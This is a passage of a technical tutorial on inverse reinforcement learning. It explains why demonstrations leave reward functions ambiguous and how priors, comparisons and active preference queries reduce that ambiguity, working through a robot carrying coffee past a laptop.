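# Preference and feature queries in reward learning: adding comparisons, rankings, priors and feature questions to demonstrations

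## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from examples of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions by how much the person wants them, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The rule is easy to write for chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as their example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. In *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), Jordan Alexander invites readers to try putting a number on how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. With IRL, the designer doesn't have to write the reward function. Instead, a person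 performs the task a few times, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain those performances, called demonstrations.

The method works at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. A route-preference function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

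A designer could also train a program to copy the demonstrations directly, but a reward function carries over better to new situations. Once somebody moves a laptop, a copied path around it is of little use, while the knowledge that the person wants distance from laptops still applies. This only helps if the algorithm has found the right reward function, and demonstrations alone are seldom enough to identify it.

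### States, trajectories and weights

IRL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. For a robot arm carrying a cup across a desk, a state might be the position of the arm and of everything on the desk, and an action might be a small movement of the joints. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the arm got there. Many versions add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An optimal policy collects the most reward on average. In IRL, the algorithm has every part of the MDP except the reward function.

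One run of the robot, a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. Comparing trajectories position by position would be hopeless, so most of the methods here summarise each one by a few features, meaning measurable aspects of behaviour such as speed or distance from the laptop. The reward is then a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ₁(ξ) is the value of its first feature (summed over the states in the trajectory), and w₁ is the weight that sets how much that feature counts. Engineers can choose the features by hand, train a network to find them, or ask a large language model to propose some from a description of the task. Once the features are fixed, learning the reward function means learning the k weights.

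### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the most favourable case. The algorithm sees the person's entire policy, and that policy is perfectly optimal. They then characterised every reward function that would make it so. Suppose the policy takes action 1 in every state (relabelling the actions can always arrange this). The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

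(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities under the two actions, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The vector (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The condition requires that taking action a now and then returning to the policy never gives a higher long-run value than taking action 1 now.

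Setting R to zero turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any policy. When all rewards are zero, no action is better than another, so any behaviour is optimal and the all-zero reward fits every possible demonstration. Many less trivial rewards also satisfy the inequalities. Doubling a solution gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Later writers call it reward ambiguity, and call the set of all reward functions that satisfy the inequalities the feasible reward set.

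Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose one reward function from the set that fits the demonstrations. Their algorithm uses linear programming to efficiently find a reward function that puts a wide gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one. It caps the size of the rewards and penalises large ones so that most states end up with a reward of zero. These rules are sensible, but they only break ties, because a wide gap fits the demonstrations no better than a narrow one. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has a related limit. It looks for behaviour whose average feature totals match the expert's, and Rawat and Rust note that this is enough to imitate the expert but not to determine the weights.

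### A person who usually picks the better path

Real people are not perfectly optimal, and an algorithm that assumes they are will read meaning into every slip. Most of the later methods therefore suppose that a person picks better options more often, without always picking the best. The usual formula is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ′))

The left side is the probability that a person with weights w demonstrates trajectory ξ. The sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have shown, and exp(x) means e to the power x. The rationality coefficient β controls how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely. At β = 1, one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely. As β grows without limit, the probability of every trajectory except those with the highest reward approaches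 zero, which matches Ng and Russell's assumption that the person is optimal.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as this kind of choice, made from all possible trajectories. They derive the Boltzmann rule by assuming only that the reward of the person's choice is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a smaller β. Economists derived the same formula from models in which the person always chooses optimally, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the person took into account. A cup passing close to a laptop is a mistake under the first interpretation, but under the second the person had a reason that none of the robot's features represent.

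Given the choice rule, Bayes' rule turns a demonstration D into beliefs about the weights:

P(w | D) ∝ P(D | w) · P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of each candidate before seeing the data, and P(w | D) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability that it would have produced the demonstration, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. With thousands of possible trajectories, the sum in the choice rule is often too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. Jeon and colleagues also point out that nobody shows the person a list of all possible trajectories, and that if the algorithm assumes the wrong list, its inference gets worse.

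### A cup, a laptop and three candidate rewards

A small example shows the ambiguity. A robot has to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop, and each path has two features, both either 0 or 1. Speed is 1 if the path is fast, and laptop distance is 1 if the cup stays well clear of the laptop. All four combinations are possible, so the person can choose among (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), with speed written first. The robot considers three candidate sets of weights. A is (2,0) and rewards only speed, B is (1,1) and rewards both features equally, and C is (0,2) and rewards only laptop distance. Each candidate has a prior probability of one third, and β is 1.

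The person demonstrates (1,1), the path that is fast and well clear of the laptop. Under A, both this path and the fast path close to the laptop have a reward of 2, and the two slow paths have a reward of 0. The probability of the demonstration under A is therefore e² / (e² + e² + 1 + 1) = 7.389 / 16.778, or 0.440. The same calculation gives its probability under each of the other two candidates.

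| Candidate | Rewards of (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) | Probability of showing (1,1) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2,0) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.440 | 0.311 |
| B (1,1) | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.534 | 0.378 |
| C (0,2) | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0.440 | 0.311 |

B gains a little probability because (1,1) is the single best path under B but only one of two equally good paths under A and under C. A and C stay exactly tied, and showing the same path again does not separate them. After ten demonstrations of (1,1), B has risen to about 0.776, while A and C have each fallen to 0.112. The robot has become more confident that the person cares about both things, but it has learned nothing about which one matters to the person if only one does.

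The tie would be harmless if the robot only worked at this desk, since (1,1) is a best path under all three candidates. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that ambiguity does no harm when every remaining reward function leads to the same outcome. At a more cluttered desk, where no path is both fast and clear of the laptop, A and C lead to opposite choices. If C is the true reward and the robot optimises A, it gets 0 when it could have got 2. Its regret, the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, is therefore 2.

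### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some reward functions produce identical behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there can separate them. Adding 5 to the reward of all four paths in the example leaves every probability the same, because the extra factor cancels in the choice rule. Doubling the weights and halving β also changes nothing. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) restricts the claim about constant shifts to tasks of fixed or otherwise controlled length, since a bonus for every step would reward a robot for taking longer. The noisy choice rule does remove the most trivial candidates. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward can rationalise any optimal behaviour but fails under maximum-entropy models, which are closely related to the Boltzmann rule. In the cup example, all-zero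 weights would give each path a probability of 0.25, and after ten demonstrations of (1,1) they would be nearly 290 times less likely than A. Even so, a set of feasible rewards remains under optimal, maximum-entropy and Boltzmann models alike, according to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call part of this ambiguity representational and regard that part as superficial. A change of units would be an example. They call the rest experimental, meaning that the person's behavior in the observed environment can't distinguish between the rewards. If a perfectly optimal person always takes (1,1) at the roomy desk, A, B and C all remain possible, but observing the same person at the cluttered desk would immediately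 separate A from C. Amin and Singh built an algorithm on this idea, which observes the same person in several environments. If it can choose any environment, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. That is an impressive result, but a household robot will rarely be able to choose its environments so freely.

With too few demonstrations, reward functions can stay tied even when more demonstrations would separate them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a limited set of demonstrations as a further source of uncertainty, and recommends keeping a posterior over reward functions instead of a single best guess, partly because the posterior can guide the search for more data. Under the choice rule with β = 1, a person with weights A takes the fast path close to the laptop 44% of the time, and a person with weights C only 6% of the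 time. If the person shows that path, (1,0), after the first demonstration, the posterior moves to 0.596 for A, 0.323 for B and 0.081 for C, which breaks the tie.

That conclusion holds only if the person was attending to the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup. The person cares about keeping the cup away from a nearby laptop but concentrates on keeping it upright and avoiding collisions, so its distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. Indifference would produce the same variation, and standard methods assign the feature a low weight in either case. Their model instead gives each feature its own rationality coefficient. When the coefficient for laptop distance is near zero, every possible weight on that feature makes the demonstrations about equally likely. The coefficient can be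 near zero because the person was distracted or because the laptop was always at the edge of the desk, out of the way, during training.

In the example, a person with weights B who forgets about the laptop is exactly as likely to show (1,0) as (1,1), so a robot whose belief moved to A after seeing (1,0) has made a mistake. If the person keeps forgetting and the robot keeps assuming full attention, further demonstrations make the mistake worse, and the robot's belief converges on A. A shortage of data and a neglected feature can look the same after two demonstrations, but collecting more of the same data fixes only the shortage.

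Armstrong and Mindermann, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), proved more generally that observed behaviour does not split uniquely into a reward function and a way of planning. An odd action may reflect an odd desire or a poor method of pursuing an ordinary one. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some of the simple splits are badly wrong. They conclude that the learner needs some assumption about the person that observation alone cannot supply. The choice of β in the cup example is one such assumption.

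Researchers have added four kinds of information to demonstrations: priors, comparisons, rankings and feature queries. A prior makes some weights more probable than others before the person demonstrates anything. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) showed how to combine a prior with an expert's actions. In a comparison, the person says which of two trajectories is better, and the designer can choose two that A and C would order differently. A ranking puts several trajectories in order from worst to best, which makes even poor demonstrations useful. In a feature query, the robot asks which features matter or account for a preference, for instance whether the laptop affected the person's choice of path. Researchers sometimes combine several of these. In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot starts from a prior that is deliberately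 vague about poorly taught features, then asks for comparisons and names the features the person should attend to.

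## Prior distributions over reward functions

At the roomy desk, no number of demonstrations of (1,1) could separate A, which rewards only speed, from C, which rewards only distance from the laptop. A prior that makes C more probable than A gives the robot a reason to prefer one path over another when the desk is cluttered. Whether that is a good reason depends on where the prior came from.

### Bayesian IRL, step by step

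Ramachandran and Amir treat the expert's reward function R as a draw from a known prior. The learner then sees a list of states and the action the expert took in each. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that stays the same over time. Each action then counts as a separate piece of evidence, and the probabilities multiply:

P(D | R) = Π exp(β·Q\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q\*(s,a′))

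The product Π is over all observed pairs of state s and action a, and the sum is over every action a′ available in s. Q\*(s,a) is the total reward the expert can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The formula uses Q\* because a good action, such as a detour around the laptop, can have a poor immediate reward. In the cup example, choosing a path is a single action, so Q\* is the reward of the path and the formula is the choice rule from the previous section.

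Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant. With three candidates this takes a minute by hand. A reward function with a separate number for each of a thousand states has far too many possible values to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward function and find its optimal policy.
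2. Propose a neighbouring reward function, one small step away.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposal. If it isn't, find the new optimal policy, starting from the old one.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposal by that of the current reward function. Move to the proposal if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
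5. Go back to step 2.

Over a long run, the algorithm visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. It only needs ratios, so the unknown constant cancels.

Step 3 takes the most computation. To find out how probable an observed action is under a proposed reward, the algorithm needs Q\*, which it gets by working out optimal behaviour for that reward. Rawat and Rust estimate that the number of operations needed to evaluate one policy exactly is roughly the cube of the number of states, or about a billion for 1,000 states. A robot arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million states. PolicyWalk saves work because a small change in the reward usually leaves the best policy nearly the same, but it still has to plan again whenever the policy changes. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference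 from Preferences* that, for tasks learned from images, finding the best policy for one reward function can take hours or days. They avoid this planning by learning from rankings.

Another solution is to compute rewards from Q-values instead of Q-values from rewards. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler that proposes Q-values, then computes the reward as Q\*(s,a) minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines this method with a neural network that outputs a mean and a spread for each Q-value. It was the first Bayesian IRL method to train on raw pixels.

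Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One of their simulated experts stopped learning just short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The average of the sampled rewards was closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policy lost less reward. The true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution while the sampler assumed a uniform one, so the method worked even though its prior was mildly wrong.

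### What the standard priors assume

When nothing else is known, Ramachandran and Amir give every state's reward the same prior distribution and treat the rewards as independent. Such priors also work for feature weights.

A uniform prior makes every value between two limits equally probable and every value outside them impossible. Under a Gaussian prior, most values are close to zero, and large ones quickly become improbable because the log-probability falls with the square of the value. A Laplace prior also peaks at zero, but its log-probability falls only with the absolute value, so it allows a few large values among many tiny ones. This makes it the usual choice when researchers expect only a few states or features to matter.

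In the cup example, a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes B about 2.7 times as probable as A or C, because B's squared weights add up to 2 (1² + 1²), while those of A and C add up to 4 (2² + 0²). A Laplace prior makes all three equally probable, since the absolute weights add up to 2 in each case. A prior that put extra probability on weights of exactly zero would make A and C more probable than B. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which applies Bayesian IRL to language models, suggests using sparsity priors in future work to learn which features matter.

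Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rules also impose a prior, even if the user doesn't intend one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when the expert is optimal and the learner sees the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior.

None of these priors can separate A from C, because they treat all features alike and A and C differ only in which feature gets the weight. A prior that separates them has to include some knowledge specific to speed and laptops.

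### Giving the robot a prior about laptops

Suppose the robot has reason to think people usually care about keeping coffee away from electronics, and starts with probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. The person again demonstrates (1,1). Multiplying by the same likelihoods as before (0.440, 0.534 and 0.440) and rescaling gives a posterior of 0.094, 0.342 and 0.564.

| Prior (A, B, C) | After one (1,1) | After ten | Odds of A to C |
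|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.311, 0.378, 0.311 | 0.112, 0.776, 0.112 | 1 to 1 throughout |
| Gaussian: 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0.189, 0.623, 0.189 | 0.048, 0.904, 0.048 | 1 to 1 throughout |
| Informed: 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.094, 0.342, 0.564 | 0.036, 0.748, 0.216 | 1 to 6 throughout |

The demonstrations raise the probability of B in every row, and after ten of them B is the most probable even under the informed prior. The odds of A to C stay the same because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which here is 0.440 / 0.440, or 1. The robot's preference for C over A therefore comes entirely from the prior, and demonstrations of (1,1) cannot support or correct it.

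That preference still matters at the cluttered desk, where the robot has to choose between a fast path close to the laptop and a slow path clear of it. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is optimal for the average reward over the posterior. With the informed prior, the average weights after one demonstration are 0.53 for speed and 1.47 for laptop distance, so the robot takes the slow path. Its expected regret is about 0.19, the 0.094 chance of A times the loss of 2. The informed prior is therefore very useful if it is right. With a uniform prior, the average weights are equal, and the robot's expected regret is 0.62 whichever path it takes.

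### What maximum entropy settles

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which can seem to avoid the choice of a prior. The method starts from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's average feature values. Suppose that ten demonstrations at the roomy desk average 0.8 for both speed and laptop distance. A robot could match these averages by taking (1,1) 80% of the time and (0,0) the other 20%, or by taking (1,1) 60% of the time and (1,0) and (0,1) 20% each. Each mixture rules out at least one path, although nothing in the averages justifies this.

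Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the most entropy, the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. In this case, it gives (1,1) a probability of 64%, (1,0) and (0,1) 16% each, and (0,0) 4%. In general, when actions have predictable results, the mixture gives each path a probability proportional to exp(R(ξ)), which is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1. The learner then adjusts the weights until the model's average feature values equal the person's.

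The entropy principle therefore selects one distribution over paths from all those with the right averages, but it does not distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same distribution. If a desk offers only a fast path close to the laptop and a slow path clear of it, weights of (2,0) and (3,1) give identical path probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two weights. At the roomy desk, these two pairs of weights would lead to different behaviour.

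Other ambiguities remain in any environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the scale of the reward still trades off against β. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour also determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. Ignoring discounting, a designer could give the robot 3 points for reaching the middle of the desk and take 3 away when it leaves, without changing its behaviour. A learner can pick one of these equivalent rewards by convention, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that if people don't behave as the model assumes, the chosen reward need not be their actual one.

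The method still needs a prior when data is scarce. After a single demonstration of (1,1), the averages are exactly 1 and 1, and the model can only match them by making both weights infinite. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues use a fitting procedure that acts much like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which amounts to a Laplace prior.

Their maximum entropy model also differs from Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model in how it assigns probabilities to choices. Suppose three routes with equal reward lead to the same place, and two of them share their first road. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. In the Bayesian model, the driver picks one action at a time, so the route that branches off alone has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. A learner using the Bayesian model can therefore infer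 a preference from behavior that reflects only the layout of the roads.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver took, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The gain over the action-by-action model is statistically significant but small. The comparison measures only route prediction, so two reward functions that predict the same routes would score the same. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the maximum-entropy model's successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, the most popular formulation of the problem.

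### Learning a prior from related tasks

Someone or something has to supply the odds of 6 to 1 in favour of C. Ramachandran and Amir built one informative prior by hand, for adventure games in which similar states tend to have related rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. Their method recovered rewards better with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian one. But writing such a prior requires an expert who already knows how rewards in that domain behave.

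Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn the prior from earlier tasks instead. They represent the reward function as a neural network and learn its initial weights. For each training task, the algorithm adjusts the weights using a few demonstrations, measures how well the adjusted network explains other demonstrations of the same task, and then changes the initial weights to improve that fit. After training on many tasks, a few adjustments are enough to reach a good reward function for a new task.

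Keeping a reward function's parameters close to their initial values has much the same effect as placing a Gaussian prior centred on those values. The two are exactly equivalent only in simple cases, and Xu and colleagues call the equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks.

The experiments took place in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to a target or carry an object from one place to another. With five demonstrations of each new task, in houses it had never seen, the agent succeeded 82.6% of the time, compared with 76.5% when learning each task from scratch. Most of the gain came from the harder carrying tasks, where success rose from 48.1% to 56.3%.

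Ordinary pre-training used the same earlier tasks but trained one network to fit all of them on average. It reached only 73.3%, worse than starting from scratch. A prior built from relevant experience can therefore still hurt performance, and in this case the result depended on whether training had prepared the network to adapt. Even the better method assumes that the new task resembles the old ones, so a robot that had learned in offices full of laptops would begin from the same starting point in a kitchen.

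### Reading a designer's reward as evidence

Often the designer has already written a reward function, which may be slightly wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat it as evidence about what the designer wants instead of as a definition. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the environment the designer had in mind:

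P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces there)

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote and w\* is the set they want. Bayes' rule gives a distribution over w\*, which can serve as the prior for any later evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe one approximation in which the robot works out how it would behave under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if the person had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary IRL.

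An engineer might test the cup robot at a desk without a laptop and write weights of (2,0), which give no value to distance from laptops. Weights of (2,2) would have produced the same behaviour at that desk, so the written reward does not change the odds between the two. The robot should remain unsure whether distance from laptops matters until it has other evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map included 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. They compared a robot that treated the written reward as the true one with a robot that inferred a posterior over reward functions and planned for the worst one it sampled. The second robot entered lava less often, even when it had no feature for lava, though it did much worse when it had to rely on a classifier that sometimes labeled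 lava as the target.

A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, so it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say the method can't be expected to work unless its prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) collects more evidence of the same kind by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, which the algorithm then combines. If one of those environments had a laptop on the desk, the engineer would have had a reason to mention it.

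### Asking a language model what matters

A language model is a convenient source of the common sense the cup robot lacks, because its training text includes a great deal about coffee and laptops. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses one on a very similar task, in which a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Each state is a list of 19 numbers for positions and rotations. For each demonstration, the language model takes an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the numbers matter.

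They tried two ways to use these marks. A hard mask sets every irrelevant number to zero before the input reaches the reward network. A soft mask leaves the numbers in place, adds random noise to the irrelevant ones during training, and penalises the network if its reward changes. If the demonstrations strongly suggest that a number matters after all, the network can still learn to use it despite the penalty.

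With soft masks, the robot needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that only fed the instruction into the network. Hard masks also worked well when they were correct, but those from the language model performed poorly. The problem got worse with more demonstrations, probably because the masks hid some of the numbers the network needed.

The language model made more errors when the instruction was vague. With a clear instruction, it marked every relevant number, and 79% of its marks were correct. With a vague one, such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and only 53% of its marks were correct. Hwang and colleagues then had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrite the instruction. This raised the share of correct marks to 71%, though the model now missed 12% of the relevant numbers.

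On demonstrations that two experts gave with a real robot arm, soft masks from the language model cut regret by 44.8% compared with the instruction-only method. Perfect masks cut it by 59.4%, so the language model's masks achieved about three quarters of that reduction. That is a strong result for a source of knowledge that takes almost no effort to query, but part of the information came from the person, who had to mention the laptop.

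Other researchers use language models at different points. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use a language model's judgement of each feature's irrelevance to set how tightly a Gaussian prior holds that feature's weight near zero. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps a uniform prior over the weights and uses the person's spoken or written corrections to edit the list of features. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write whole reward functions as code, and they search for one that explains the expert's behaviour. Their prior is implicit, because the search can only find rewards that the language model is likely to write.

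### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the person at the desk has weights A and cares only about speed, while the robot starts with odds of 6 to 1 for C over A. How much harm this prior does depends on what the person demonstrates. The fast path close to the laptop, (1,0), is about 7.4 times as probable under A as under C, so one demonstration of it is enough to put A ahead. If the starting odds were 1,000 to 1 for C, four such demonstrations would be enough, provided the person showed no slow path clear of the laptop in the meantime.

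If the person keeps showing (1,1), the robot grows more confident in B, but the error remains because C is still six times as probable as A. The average weight on laptop distance is therefore always slightly higher than the average weight on speed. At the cluttered desk, the robot takes the slow path every time, with a regret of 2 each time, whereas with a uniform prior it would have been undecided.

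A prior probability of exactly zero is even worse, because multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero. If the robot had assigned A zero probability at the start, even a thousand demonstrations of (1,0) would not raise that probability. A hard mask that wrongly deletes a feature causes the same problem. A small probability is much safer than zero because demonstrations can still increase it.

Comparing the odds before and after the demonstrations shows which of the robot's beliefs come from evidence. The posterior alone does not show this, because a robot that is 56% sure of C has the same posterior whether it learned this from the person or assumed it. If the odds between two reward functions were 1 to 6 both times, the person has not yet given any information about which of the two is right. The robot could get some by showing them a fast path close to the laptop and a slow path clear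 of it, and asking which they prefer.

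## Comparing two trajectories, and choosing which pair to show

A person can compare two trajectories without performing either. This helps because many people struggle to steer a robot arm, and even a skilled performance may not show what the person wants. For example, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves.

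Answering comparisons also takes less physical effort than guiding a robot's arm. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to rate how demanding it was to answer comparisons, and compared their ratings with those of 12 others who had taught a robot by guiding its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding, but with groups this small, that difference could be due to chance.

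### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual model of the answer is the Boltzmann choice rule with only two options. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | w) = exp(β·R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β·R(ξ₁)) + exp(β·R(ξ₂))]

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)])), so only the difference between the two rewards matters. With β = 1, the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory when the difference is 0, and chooses the better one with probability 0.73 when it is 1 and 0.88 when it is 2. The sum in the denominator has two terms instead of thousands. The robot also knows exactly which options the person was choosing between, whereas it has to guess them when it learns from a demonstration.

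Starting from a uniform prior, after one demonstration of (1,1), the cup robot gives A (speed only) a probability of 0.311, B (both) 0.378 and C (laptop distance only) 0.311. It then shows the person two paths, the slow one clear of the laptop (0,1) and the fast one close to it (1,0). The person prefers (0,1).

| Candidate | Belief before | Probability of preferring (0,1) | Product | Belief after |
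|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2,0) | 0.311 | 0.119 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| B (1,1) | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.189 | 0.378 |
| C (0,2) | 0.311 | 0.881 | 0.274 | 0.548 |

Dividing the products by their total, 0.5, gives the last column. C is now 7.4 times as probable as A. The informed prior in the previous section favoured C by a similar factor of 6, but that preference was the robot's assumption, while this one comes from the person. At the cluttered desk, where the robot must choose between these two paths, it now takes the slow one, and its expected regret falls from 0.62 to 0.15.

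The probability of B has not changed, because someone who values both features equally would pick either path half the time. The answer could also be a mistake. A person with weights A would give it 12% of the time, and one opposite answer to the same question would make A and C equally likely again, with B at about 0.59.

Suppose the robot had instead asked the person to compare (1,1) with (0,0), the slow path close to the laptop. This question is easy for the person, but the reward difference is 2 under all three candidates, so under each one the person chooses (1,1) with probability 0.881. Whichever answer the person gives, the robot multiplies all three probabilities by the same number, so its belief stays the same.

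### Why one answer carries at most one bit

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed: H = −Σ p·log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The answer to the comparison lowered the entropy of the cup robot's belief from 1.579 bits to 1.284, so it provided about 0.29 bits of information.

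An answer cannot provide more information about the weights than there was uncertainty about what the answer would be. A comparison with two possible answers therefore provides at most 1 bit. Telling apart a million equally probable candidates takes at least 20 comparisons, because 19 can distinguish only 2¹⁹, or about 524,000.

The robot gets the full bit only from a question that splits its belief exactly in half, with each half predicting a different answer for certain. Real questions yield less because people sometimes make mistakes or have no preference between the two trajectories. Even a perfectly reliable person would give the cup robot only 0.62 bits when comparing (0,1) with (1,0), because someone with weights B is indifferent and has to answer at random.

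Because each answer provides so little information, the choice of question matters a great deal. Ideally the robot would plan a whole sequence of questions, but this is computationally intractable in general. Most methods instead greedily pick the best next question, update the belief with the answer, and repeat.

### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) treat every possible set of weights as a point inside a ball. Each answer makes some points less probable, which they call removing volume, and the robot shows the pair of trajectories whose answer should remove the most.

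When the person gives answer q, the robot multiplies the probability of each candidate by P(q | w). Before rescaling, the products add up to P(q), the probability that the robot gave to that answer in advance. The answer has therefore removed 1 − P(q). Averaging over the possible answers gives

Volume removed = Σ P(q)·(1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ P(q)²

For two trajectories, the largest possible value is 0.5, reached when the robot considers both answers equally likely. In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues' method approached the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them.

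The formula has a serious flaw, because it depends only on how well the robot can predict the answer, and an answer can be unpredictable even when it would teach the robot nothing. For (0,1) against (1,0), the cup robot expects each answer with probability 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If it shows the person (1,1) twice and asks which is better, each answer again has probability 0.5, so the score is the same. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that no question scores higher than a set of identical trajectories. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair tends to get stuck on a different pair before it reaches an identical one.

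### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain, the expected reduction in the entropy of the belief. There are two equivalent ways to write it:

Information gain = H(w) − average of H(w | answer)

Information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

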